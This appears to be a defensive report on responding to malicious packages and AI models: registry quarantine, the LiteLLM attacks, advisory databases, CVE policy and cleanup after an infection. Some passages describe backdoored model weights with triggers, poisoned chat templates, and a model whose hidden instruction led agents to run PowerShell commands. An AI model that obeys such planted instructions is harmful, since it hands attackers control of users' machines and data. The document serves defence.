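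Until August 2024, PyPI administrators' main tool for handling a malware report was deleting the whole project, and they often banned anyone from reusing its name. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* calls such removals "pretty much irrevocable", because staff can rebuild only some of the records and the work is slow. Administrators who were unsure about a report had to risk either deleting a legitimate project or leaving up one that stole passwords.

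PyPI administrators can also quarantine a project, which stops installers from fetching it and its owner from changing it. The files stay in place, and an administrator can later restore the project or delete it. PyPI made the controls simple enough to use on a phone because administrators often work on reports at night and on holidays. Blocking the owner's changes also preserves evidence. On Hugging Face, by contrast, Mir2k was still editing chat templates four days after the first upload.

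PyPI also has a milder measure called yanking, meant for releases with mistakes in them. Installers skip a yanked release unless the user has asked for that exact version. This works well for an ordinary bug, because products built on the release keep working. It would work badly for malware, because a company that had specified the malicious version would keep installing it on new machines.

Between August and December 2024, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects and removed all but one, which they released. That project contained obfuscated code, meaning code deliberately made hard to read, which PyPI's rules forbid. The owner corrected it after the administrators contacted them.

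The scanners did far worse in Ali and Case's check on Hugging Face, where 557 of 565 flags were wrong. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because administrators reviewed the PyPI reports before quarantining anything. The same small group also decided which projects to remove afterwards, so we can't tell from the PyPI record how often they were mistaken.

PyPI then planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. One proposal required reports from two observers, or from one observer and one ordinary user. Only one ordinary user's report would count, so fake accounts alone couldn't get a project quarantined. An automatic system of this kind was working by March 2026.

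### A status that programs can read

PyPI at first showed a project's status only on its web pages. PEP 792 (a PEP is a formal proposal to change Python or its tools) set a standard for making the status readable by programs, and PyPI adopted it in August 2025 (PyPI, 2025). The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* defines four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Can the owner upload? | Can users download? |
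|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The default | Yes | Yes |
| Archived | The project expects no more updates | No | Yes |
| Quarantined | Generally unsafe, for example because of malware | No | No |
| Deprecated | Obsolete, and perhaps replaced by another project | Yes | Yes |

A registry need not adopt all of these statuses, and PyPI began with the first three. Installers may warn users about any status except "active". A quarantined project has nothing to install, so the warning only tells users why the installation failed. An engineer who sees "quarantined" has a reason to check for malware, whereas Hugging Face's "disabled" can also mean that a repository was empty.

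The standard has an optional field for the reason, but PyPI wasn't yet filling it in when it introduced the markers, which leaves some room for misunderstanding. In the public discussion of *PEP 792*, one commenter asked for the description to mention that quarantine can be temporary, so that people wouldn't take it as proof of malware. The commenter also worried that marking some projects as unsafe might encourage people to believe everything else on PyPI is safe.

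The marker also shows only the project's current state, so people who check after the quarantine ends won't see it. LiteLLM's quarantine in March 2026 lasted about seven hours, so a company that checked its packages once a night could have seen "active" both before and after it. Advisory databases are a better source for past incidents because they keep a permanent record of bad versions.

### LiteLLM and Telnyx

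LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, and three days later they did the same to the library of Telnyx, a communications company. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages whose misleading names trick people into choosing them. These attackers instead put malware into packages that many people already used.

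PyPI's *Incident Report* traces both attacks to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that exposed the credentials needed to publish new releases. The projects had referred to Trivy by a label that could be moved to different code, much as the name "main" on a model hub can point to a new revision. The malware collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to the attackers.

PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after thirteen users reported it with the site's button for reporting malware. It quarantined Telnyx automatically after trusted reporters flagged it. LiteLLM was attacked again in October, through its own release system.

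| | LiteLLM, March | Telnyx, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| From upload to first report or discovery | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | Just under 1 h 20 min |
| From then until PyPI stopped offering it | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min | About 25 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | About 1 h 43 min |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | Over 119,000 | Not reported | About 49,000 |

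The automatic quarantine of Telnyx took 45 minutes longer after the first report than the one for LiteLLM. This may be because an automatic system has to wait for enough reports, and fewer people use Telnyx. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026), the advisory for the Telnyx attack, credits two reporters, one from Google and one from the security company Endor Labs, which would fit the threshold in PyPI's earlier proposal. The upload came at 03:51 UTC, late evening or night in the Americas, when an automatic system is most useful. Without it, the quarantine might have taken even longer.

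The companies' own notices give different times from PyPI's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. That would mean nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM together, so PyPI's figure is more plausible. Telnyx (2026) gives a longer window than PyPI, from 03:51 until 10:13 UTC, which is more than six hours. Anyone searching old records for an infection should use the longest window that a credible source gives, because checking a few extra hours takes little effort. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, long after the 40-minute window it reported.

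PyPI quarantines whole projects, so people couldn't install the clean versions of LiteLLM either. PyPI considered quarantining single releases when it designed the feature in 2024, but put this off because it thought an established project would rarely need it, and two established projects later needed it in one week. At LiteLLM's usual rate, people would have tried to install it about 700,000 times during the seven hours. Even so, quarantining the whole project was probably right at first, since nobody could be sure which versions the attackers had tampered with. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware, initially identified only version 1.82.8 and added 1.82.7 later.

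PyPI lifted both quarantines after the malicious versions were gone. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the LiteLLM versions as "yanked", while LiteLLM's notice describes them as removed. If they were only yanked, anyone who had specified one of those versions would still have received the malware.

### How many people install the newest version

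PyPI used the March attack on LiteLLM to estimate how many installations simply take the newest version. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which averages about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

780 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

The malicious versions were the newest, so an installation that fetched one had probably not specified a version. From this, PyPI concluded that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. The share would be 39% if there were 20 million installations a week, and 53% if there were 15 million.

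This is a rough estimate, since installations vary with the time of day and the download count includes mirrors and security scanners.

The other half of the installations were mostly safe because their owners had chosen a version in advance. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) was safe for the same reason. PyPI recommends going further with a lock file, which records each package's hash as well as its version number. A commit hash gives users of a model hub similar protection against later changes.

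### The second attack on LiteLLM

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to get into the tool and found a token with full control over LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

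LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Version 1.107.0 was published at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October.

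LiteLLM had tightened its security after March, but its own system still "built, signed and published" the malware. A digital signature shows which system produced a file, and this one was genuine. Signed models would have the same weakness if an attacker took over a developer's release system.

The malicious version was gone from PyPI by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. That delay of nearly an hour is a good reason to decide beforehand who can take down each copy.

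Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. By then the package had been off PyPI for less than three hours. PyPI removed the package quickly, but that couldn't protect people who had already installed it unless they also heard about the malware and changed their keys that same afternoon. The malware ran every time Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM, so some victims may not have known where to look.

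### Waiting before installing a new release

By PyPI's count, all three attacks were over within four hours, so a user who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. PyPI recommends automating this wait with a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. The installer uv already had such a setting in March 2026, and pip was about to add one. PyPI's example uses three days, which is now also the default in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages.

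Some new releases fix security flaws, and users remain exposed while they wait to install them, so Dependabot doesn't delay security updates. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* pointed out that an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix. Another replied that such a label would attract more attention from the software's maintainers.

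A stronger objection in the same discussion is that if everyone waits three days, nobody will notice an attack until the fourth day. The objection has some merit, since 13 of the reports about LiteLLM came from ordinary users. But security companies scan new packages without waiting for anyone to install them, and some users will always want the newest version. Waiting would probably delay the discovery of attacks a little and still protect most of the people who waited.

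A three-day wait would often be too short for models. It would have protected people from the fake Privacy Filter, but probably not from the fake Qwen2 model, the first Mir2k model or the anthfu repositories. Two weeks would probably have covered all four cases, but few people who want to try a new model will wait that long. Companies can wait more easily, because they seldom need a stranger's compressed copy in its first two weeks.

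A waiting period on a model hub would also have to apply to each revision, or an attacker could upload a harmless model, wait two weeks and then add the malware. The hub would need to use its own record of when each revision arrived, because the date in a Git commit comes from the uploader's computer.

PyPI has closed a similar loophole. Owners could once add files to a release years after publishing it, so an attacker with a stolen password could have put malware into an old, trusted version. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule that has prevented this since July. PyPI knew of no attacker who had used the method. Before introducing the rule, it checked how many honest developers would be affected, and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added files for the latest Python version more than 14 days after a release.

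### Speed and staff

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports. It dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. These are PyPI's own figures, and they measure time from the report rather than the upload, so they leave out any exposure before the report. In the March attacks, about half of the exposure came before the first report.

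PyPI had one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, supported by volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to Hopper's *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (2026). PyPI receives more than 2,000 reports a year, or five or six a day, and each may involve reading unfamiliar code. It manages this partly because reporters have to point to the suspicious lines, so the administrators don't have to search for them.

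The arrangement is also fragile, because a report that doesn't trigger the automatic system may have to wait if Fiedler is ill and the volunteers are busy. PyPI wrote in 2024 that asking volunteers for more hours wasn't sustainable, and uploads have risen since. By spring 2026, PyPI was gaining 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the average for 2025.

### npm's placeholders

npm doesn't rely only on reports. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* describes automatic checks that scan packages for known malware and run them to look for suspicious behaviour. When someone does report a package, npm follows four steps: its staff confirm the report, remove the package, publish a placeholder under the same name and issue an advisory. They also decide whether to ban the uploader.

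The placeholder is a harmless, nearly empty package, usually numbered 0.0.1-security. According to its description in npm's *security-holder*, the original package "contained malicious code" and npm's security team removed it. Nobody else can register the name while the placeholder occupies it, so a program that still requests the newest version of the package gets the placeholder instead of a stranger's code.

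Reserving names this way would also prevent the takeovers that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated on Hugging Face. A model hub could do it without a dummy model, by keeping the disabled page and refusing all downloads.

A placeholder can do harm if it ends up on the wrong package. On 9 June 2026, npm's software put security placeholders on at least 13 harmless packages with one-character names, such as "c", "x" and "3". Gooding (2026), in *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders*, reports that the older versions were still available but the "latest" label pointed to the placeholder. Anyone who installed one of these packages without specifying a version could have got an empty package, and a lock file could have recorded the placeholder version.

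npm confirmed that the cause was a bug and corrected the packages the same day. The damage seems to have been small. A similar error on a popular package or model could break many products at once, though, and lead companies to change passwords and wipe computers for no reason. Before a registry or hub puts a malware label on something established and widely used, a person should confirm it.

### What model hubs could copy

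| Step | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A malware button that sends the report to administrators | A malware form that asks for the affected versions | A general form that opens a public discussion, or an email to the security team |
| Reversible hold | Quarantine, which also stops the owner from making changes | None in its four published steps | Disabling, which keeps the files, but no published rules for a hold during an investigation |
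| Name protection | Administrators often ban reuse of the name | A placeholder occupies the name | Strangers could register the names of deleted accounts |
| Status a program can read | "Quarantined", while the hold lasts | The placeholder's version number | "Disabled", which doesn't distinguish malware from other causes |
| Speed | 92% of reports handled within 24 hours in 2025 | No figure in its published steps | Usually a day or two after a report, judging from a few known cases |
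| Single versions | Staff can remove one release, but quarantine covers the whole project | Reporters list the affected versions | The hub can remove one revision, but disabling covers the whole repository |

Some of the differences come from the nature of models. An administrator can check a report of a malicious package by reading the line of code it points to. A weight backdoor has no such line, so staff have to repeat a test with the trigger. Two trusted reporters could also make the same mistake if both relied on the same scanner. Automatic quarantine would therefore be a poor fit for suspected weight backdoors, at least without a working trigger.

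Taking down a model also achieves less than taking down a package. A package normally lists the other packages it needs by name, and the installer fetches them from the registry. When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, it also stopped LiteLLM from reaching new users through packages that depended on it. Disabling a model does not stop its weights from reaching new users through its derivatives, which contain their own copies.

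Hugging Face also holds far more data than PyPI, which makes it expensive to rescan everything whenever a new kind of attack appears. Hopper puts PyPI's current files at about 36 terabytes. The GGUF files on Hugging Face alone held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November 2026, about 70 times as much, and the hub gains more than three times as many new models each day as PyPI gains projects. But code payloads and template backdoors are often in small files or at known positions in large ones, which a hub can check without reading all the weights.

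The remaining differences are mostly a matter of choice. A model hub could add a malware category to its report form, reserve the names of removed accounts, and use a separate status for suspected malware. PyPI does all three with one full-time safety engineer, and a hub company that Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion can presumably afford similar staffing.

Hugging Face could also give extra weight to reports from researchers with a good record, since several security companies already search the hub for malware. A Reddit user and HiddenLayer both reported the fake Privacy Filter repository. If HiddenLayer had been a trusted reporter, those two reports would have met the threshold in PyPI's early proposal, and the hub could have blocked downloads as soon as the second one arrived.

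The main argument against such a system is that a mistaken or dishonest reporter could take down a competitor's model. PyPI limits this risk by choosing which reporters to trust and making every quarantine reversible. A hub could also have staff review automatic holds on its most popular models first, because a false alarm there would break the most products and a real attack would reach the most people.

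## Automatic alerts and identifiers for known-bad files

A package registry usually can't identify who installed a malicious package, but many of those people can still get a warning because their own software checks their projects against public advisories. An advisory lists the package's name and its malicious versions, and a project's dependency list shows which packages and versions it uses. The software raises an alert if the same package and version appear in both.

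This system leaves out most AI models. Advisory databases have had no place to list them, and projects rarely record which revision of a model they use.

### How one match works

In July 2025 attackers used phishing to break into num2words, a Python library that spells out numbers, and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. GitHub published an advisory on 31 July, and CIRCL (2025), an incident response centre in Luxembourg, has a copy. The advisory lists version 0.5.16 as malicious, with instructions to remove it.

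Suppose a company's project has a lock file with an entry for num2words 0.5.16. Every night a scanner looks up each entry in an advisory database by registry, name and version. It finds the advisory for that version and shows it to the engineer responsible. If the project had used an older version, the scanner would not have raised an alert.

PyPI didn't need to know that the company used num2words. A scanner that queries an online database reveals the project's packages to whoever runs the database, but scanners can also search a local copy. docs.rs' *osv-db 0.3.0* documents a library that keeps such a copy up to date.

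Many databases publish advisories in the OSV format, so one scanner can read them all. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* explains that each record refers to exact package versions or commit hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) collects records of malicious packages in this format. These records have identifiers that begin with "MAL", whereas those for ordinary software flaws usually begin with "CVE".

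*Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) demonstrates the matching with LiteLLM, one of the Python libraries that attackers compromised in March 2026. Douglas turned a project's package list into a software bill of materials, a standard inventory of a program's components, and scanned it. The scanner marked LiteLLM as malicious, with the identifier MAL-2026-2144.

Such a scanner doesn't examine a package's contents, so Douglas could test one with a harmless dummy package called "reuests", the name of a malicious imitation of the popular library "requests". Version numbers must also match exactly. Douglas gives 1.14.1 as a compromised version of the JavaScript library axios, but a sample query in the same post uses 1.4.1. A dependency list with that typo would not trigger an alert.

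Most malicious packages get a record within three days, according to Douglas, so a project that passes a check on the day of installation may fail one later in the week. Repeated checks can still miss an infection. Malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for less than three hours in March. If a company's server installed one and updated to a clean version the next day, its current package list would look harmless, although the attackers may already have its passwords. The company would have to search its old installation records to find the infection.

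### GitHub's malware alerts

GitHub's Dependabot tool does this matching for projects stored on GitHub. On 15 June 2022 GitHub announced alerts about malicious packages, but it soon paused them because many seemed to be wrong. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* traces most of the disputed alerts to substitution attacks. In a substitution attack, someone learns the name of a package in a company's private registry and publishes malware under the same name in a public one, hoping the company's computers will fetch it instead.

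Dependabot didn't check which registry a project used, so it warned companies that had only ever installed their own harmless package. The problem was worst for customers who ran GitHub on their own servers, and GitHub offered a script to delete all their malware advisories and alerts.

GitHub relaunched Dependabot's malware alerts for npm packages in March 2026, nearly four years later. Users now have to switch them on, and Dependabot shows them separately from alerts about ordinary flaws, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*. When a user switches them on, Dependabot also checks the project against older advisories, which helps people who installed a malicious package before the alerts existed.

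By default, the new alerts cover packages with some malicious versions but not packages in which every version is malicious. This should avoid most clashes with private names, because a substitution attack normally creates an entirely malicious package. But a project that installed "reuests" by mistake would presumably get no alert unless someone had changed the setting.

The relaunched alerts covered only npm at first, so they could not warn users about the attack on LiteLLM that month. In July 2026 GitHub began importing OpenSSF's records, which extended the alerts to PyPI and other registries (GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems*).

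An alert system for models would face the same problem with names. A company's internal registry might contain a model with the same name as someone else's model on Hugging Face. Including file hashes in the advisory would prevent most of these false alerts, since unrelated models don't have the same hash. The advisory would still need the name, because an edited copy has a different hash.

### Why most models are outside the system

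Every OSV record for a package must identify the package's ecosystem, such as PyPI or npm. The list of permitted ecosystems had 48 entries in April 2026, according to the copy in osv-db. It included Microsoft's VS Code extensions but not Hugging Face or any other model hub. A shorter list in OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* had no model hub in June either. OpenSSF accepts reports only about packages from ecosystems OSV supports, so someone who found a malicious model could not add it to the collection.

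Adding Hugging Face would probably not require a new format, because OSV records can already refer to commit hashes, which Hugging Face uses to identify revisions. The list already includes VS Code extensions, so it isn't limited to programming libraries. A record for one of the Mir2k models could name the repository, mark every revision as malicious and include the hash of the hidden trojan.

Model hubs would also benefit from OpenSSF's procedure for handling mistaken reports. If a report is entirely wrong, OpenSSF moves it to a separate folder and adds the withdrawal date. A scanner can read that date and cancel the alert, whereas a correction to a blog post may never reach the people who read the original.

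It would be harder to get projects to record which models they use. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 fairly popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version, always in the program's code. In 236 projects (59%), the code was the only place that mentioned the models. Some programs take a model's name from a variable or from a command the user types, so a scanner that reads the code may not find it.

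The missing revisions matter less for the attacks seen so far than these figures suggest. Attackers had created the repositories that held the fake Qwen2 model, the fake Privacy Filter and the five GGUF models, so matching the repository's name would have been enough. An alert needs the revision if an attacker hijacks a good model, as one did with the LiteLLM software package. Without it, every project that uses the model would get the alert, including those with a clean copy.

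Models also tend to stay in a project for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. The set of models a project used changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%), about a third as often as software libraries did, and developers usually added models without removing old ones. An alert that arrives a year late could therefore still be useful. These figures don't include changes to a model's own files.

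Some people have no dependency list to check. The victims of the fake Privacy Filter cloned a folder and ran a script, and someone who opens a GGUF file in a desktop program may not have a software project at all. Scanning the files on their computers would help these people more.

Commercial products cover part of the gap. For example, the security company Socket began experimental scanning of Hugging Face models in October 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem*). A scanner that inspects files can find malware that nobody has reported yet, but a public record would also reach people who don't use Socket's product.

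### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials extends the software inventory to models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software inventories, can both describe models and datasets. To be useful after an attack, a model's entry should include the hub, the repository name, the commit hash, the hash of each file and the parent model.

For example, if the file's hash had been on record, a company that used the timdedid model from Ollama would have been able to match it to an advisory about the Hugging Face copies. The parent field could help with weight backdoors, because an alert about the original model could also reach people who use its derivatives. However, many uploaders don't declare the parent, so the author of a bill of materials may not know what to enter.

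It is unclear how many organisations produce these inventories, but few open-source projects had the necessary information in a form that a program can read easily. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, only 23 of the 401 projects (6%) named all their models in configuration files, which are easy to read this way. None of the 401 gave a model's version in a configuration file or in its documentation. Practice may have improved since early 2024, and companies whose customers demand an inventory may do better.

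A tool could avoid much of this problem by taking the inventory from the local cache on the computer that runs the model. The cache already holds the commit hashes and usually the hashes of large files. The inventory would show what the machine downloaded, including any model whose name never appears in the code, but it would miss files that someone had copied to another folder.

### Whether a malicious model should get a CVE number

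The CVE Program has catalogued software flaws since 1999. Each flaw gets a number, such as CVE-2026-4372 for the Transformers flaw described earlier. Hundreds of organisations have permission to assign these numbers, and many companies build their security routines around them. A malicious model with a CVE number would therefore appear in reports that their staff already read.

Some malicious packages have received CVE numbers, and this was becoming more common, according to a message to the board of the CVE Program (2018). One example was CVE-2018-3779, for active-support, a Ruby package that contained a backdoor.

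The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid CVE numbers for "general purpose deliberately malicious code", but allow one when somebody has modified a product to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. An organisation that assigns numbers must not decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI, and it must not give a number to a flaw that someone created for teaching or research.

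Before most of the recent attacks, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) asked what would change if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. Their paper, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, separates flaws in a learning algorithm from flaws in a "model object", meaning one trained model. The distinction is useful because a flaw in an algorithm may affect every model trained with it, whereas a weight backdoor affects one model and its derivatives.

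Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVE numbers proposed for models describe flaws outside the model itself. If a pickle file runs malicious code, Nvidia blames the unsafe format and the framework that loads it, since a safer format removes the risk. If a prompt tricks a model into a bad answer, Nvidia expects the application to limit the damage. It would leave tampered weights and compromised repositories to other supply-chain protections. Nvidia sees a possible exception for a model deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because the harm is then specific to one identifiable set of weights.

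In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks points out that CVE excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets because it has focused on flaws rather than malicious components. Palo Alto Networks wants a catalogue of such risks that works with established systems, including CVE, because companies already use them.

Two cases show where these positions differ. The first, the fake Privacy Filter, was a code payload whose malware was in a script beside the model. The second is a hypothetical weight backdoor, in which an attacker takes over the account that publishes a popular model and uploads a revision with a trigger trained into it.

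| Position | Fake Privacy Filter | Backdoored revision of a popular model |
|---|---|---|
| CVE rules of August 2026 | Probably no number, because the script was ordinary malware | A number is allowed but not required |
| Nvidia | No number for the model | A number may be justified |
| Palo Alto Networks | A catalogue of malicious components should cover it | A catalogue should cover it, and CVE currently doesn't |
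| SEI's distinction | Doesn't fit, because the harm was in neither the algorithm nor the weights | A flaw in one model object |

Nvidia's argument works well for flaws in the software that loads models, because fixing the software protects users from every file that exploits the flaw, including files nobody has found yet. But the fake Privacy Filter didn't need a flaw in any framework. HiddenLayer found that the infection began when a user ran the supplied script on Windows, so no update to PyTorch or Transformers would have prevented it. Nvidia would presumably treat this as a supply-chain problem, but OpenSSF's public collection of supply-chain attacks did not cover models, so Palo Alto Networks is right that there is a gap.

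That doesn't mean CVE should fill the whole gap. The CVE rules give the first chance to assign a number to the organisation most closely responsible for a product, often its supplier, and allow it up to 72 hours to respond once the flaw is public. Under the rules, others who plan to assign a number should also try to notify the supplier, who for a malicious upload would be the attacker. OpenSSF also appears to add thousands of malicious packages a year, since LiteLLM's record from late March was number 2144 for 2026. Giving each one a CVE number would make it harder for companies to find the flaws they need to fix.

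A weight backdoor in a hijacked model is a better fit for a CVE number, because there is an honest developer to contact, users need to know which revision is safe, and the same harm may exist in derivatives with different names and hashes. Under the CVE rules, products that share the same vulnerable code share one number. If the programme treated weights like code, one number could cover the original model and every affected derivative. Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks hold similar positions on this case. But the case remains hypothetical, and the rule about research would exclude most publicly known backdoored models.

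Malicious uploads probably belong in OpenSSF's collection, with CVE numbers reserved for legitimate models that someone has compromised. OSV would have to accept model hubs, but the CVE rules would need little or no change.

Larger changes to CVE seem unlikely soon. In October 2025, the programme's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications, not models. Participants at a July 2026 meeting identified gaps in how CVE records identify products but didn't clearly agree on broader reforms, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). For now, the rules advise organisations to assign a CVE number when they can't decide a difficult case.

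### Switching off installed copies

Some software companies can disable malicious products on users' computers as well as warn about them. When Microsoft removes a malicious extension from the store for VS Code, its code editor, the editor also uninstalls existing copies and blocks new installations. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code by June 2025 and removed 110 of them. Google can similarly disable malicious Chrome extensions remotely, and Mozilla maintains a blocklist for Firefox.

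This requires no list of users and no action from them, which is a large advantage because few people act on an email.

The main objection is that one mistake can affect millions of people at once. On 26 February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme, a colour theme extension for VS Code with nearly four million installations, after two outside researchers reported malicious code in it. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that Microsoft forcibly uninstalled the extension and banned its developer, Mattia Astorino, whose extensions had more than 13 million installations.

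The suspicious code came from an outdated component, and the extension was harmless. Microsoft restored it two weeks later and apologised. "We moved fast and we messed up," wrote Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president. Astorino complained that Microsoft had never contacted him and said he could have fixed the problem in 30 seconds. Meanwhile, the UAE Cyber Security Council had issued an alert that repeated the accusation.

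Microsoft's researchers had confirmed the outside report, so human review didn't prevent this mistake. Contacting Astorino might have prevented it, since PyPI settled a similar case in 2024 by contacting the owner. Contacting an unknown uploader first can alert an attacker, but a developer with millions of users and a long record is much more likely to be honest or the victim of a hijacking.

Remote removal also works only in software that the company controls. Microsoft removed two malicious extensions, C++ Playground and HTTP Format, but both remained available on Open VSX, a separate store that serves editors such as Cursor and Windsurf (eSecurity Planet's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Steal Code From 17K Developers*). This limit would matter even more for models, because Hugging Face could change its own download library but not the many other programs that open a GGUF file from a folder.

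Disabling a model by mistake could do more damage than removing a colour theme. Remote disabling would also give Hugging Face, and Nvidia if it completes its purchase, power over software on other people's machines. An attacker who gained control of the blocklist could shut down popular models everywhere at once.

There is still a good case for limited automatic blocking. A library that checks cached files against a list of known malware could also refuse to load a match, explain why, and leave the file on disk. Keeping the file would preserve evidence and make a mistaken block easy to reverse. Companies could override the block after reading the explanation, and the hub could publish the full list so that outsiders can challenge any entry. The library should only warn about a suspected backdoor in a model's weights until someone has demonstrated a working trigger.

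## What a downloader has to do

A person who learns that a model on their computer is malicious first has to find out what kind of harm it can do. If it contained malware that has run, they need to wipe the computer and change their passwords. A backdoor in the template or the weights may not harm the computer, but it makes everything the model has produced suspect.

Official guidance covers only part of this work. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) describes how to respond to cyber attacks in general. NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries released jointly in March 2026, discusses malicious models but mostly explains how to avoid them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents a plan to update NIST's advice for attacks on AI.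 For now, most detailed instructions come from security companies and industry groups.

### Whether the harmful part ran

A malicious file does no harm while it only sits on a disk. What sets it off differs from one attack to the next.

| Model | What had to happen before it did harm |
|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Someone ran `start.bat` or `loader.py` on Windows |
| Fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 | A program loaded the weights |
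| Models from the mining campaign | Someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on |
| Mir2k's models | A person or an agent ran the command that the model printed |
| timdedid's models | An agent received a message containing "What is", obeyed the hidden instruction and had permission to use PowerShell |

If none of this happened, the downloader can delete every copy and doesn't need to wipe the computer or change passwords. In Hugging Face's cache, the snapshot folder usually holds only pointers, so the downloader also has to delete the actual file in the store.

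It is harder to be sure that nothing happened, because a colleague may have loaded the same copy from a shared folder, or an automatic job may have done so overnight. NHIMG, an industry group, advises looking for other jobs that fetch files from the same place and reading the histories of notebooks, the documents in which many researchers run code. KIberblick warns that finding no traces still doesn't prove that a machine is clean. If there is real doubt and the machine holds important keys, wiping it is the better choice, even if that wastes a day, because a stolen cloud key can expose a whole company's data.

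### After a code payload has run

Once malware has run, deleting the model is not enough, because the malware may be able to run without it. The Mir2k trojan leaves its own folder on the machine, and a scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes.

HiddenLayer wrote the most detailed instructions, for people who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows. It advises them to isolate the machine, then wipe and reinstall it instead of trying to clean it. Isolation stops the malware from sending out more data or receiving new commands. Users shouldn't try to stop the malware themselves, because the Mir2k trojan marks its process as critical to the system, and ending that process crashes Windows.

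Reinstalling Windows is safer than cleaning it because the Privacy Filter malware ran with the highest Windows permissions. The attacker could also change the malware at any time, so victims infected on different days might have different versions. NIST includes rebuilding systems and changing passwords among the usual recovery steps.

HiddenLayer recommends changing every password, key and token stored on the machine, including those in browsers, password managers and file-transfer programs. The user also has to sign out of all active sessions, because stolen cookies may still work after a password change. The user has to move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean device, because anyone with the old wallet's recovery phrase can recreate that wallet elsewhere.

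The sources seem to disagree about when to replace credentials. HiddenLayer says to change them once the machine is isolated, while NHIMG says to reissue short-lived credentials only after rebuilding it. The owner can follow both by cancelling the old credentials immediately from a clean device and putting no new ones on the affected machine until it has been rebuilt.

HiddenLayer also tells companies to block the attacker's addresses and search old network logs for connections to them. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an attack continue unnoticed on other machines.

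For the fake Qwen2 model, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* adds a check for command shells started by Python. The damage from a reverse shell is harder to estimate than that from an infostealer, which usually collects a fixed list of things. An attacker with a reverse shell can do anything the user could, including trying to reach other computers on the network.

### When the template is poisoned

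A poisoned template is easy to find once someone looks for it. A GGUF file stores the template in its `tokenizer.chat_template` field. Other models keep it in a file named `chat_template.jinja` or in a field of `tokenizer_config.json` (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*). The user can compare it with the original company's template, then replace it or download the model again from a trusted source. A program that is already running may still have the old template in memory, so it needs a restart.

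Anyone who downloaded one of Mir2k's models also has to remove the trojan at the end of the file. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can remove both, but KIberblick had not tested it and suggested reading its code before running it in isolation. Most users would do better to delete the file and get a clean model elsewhere.

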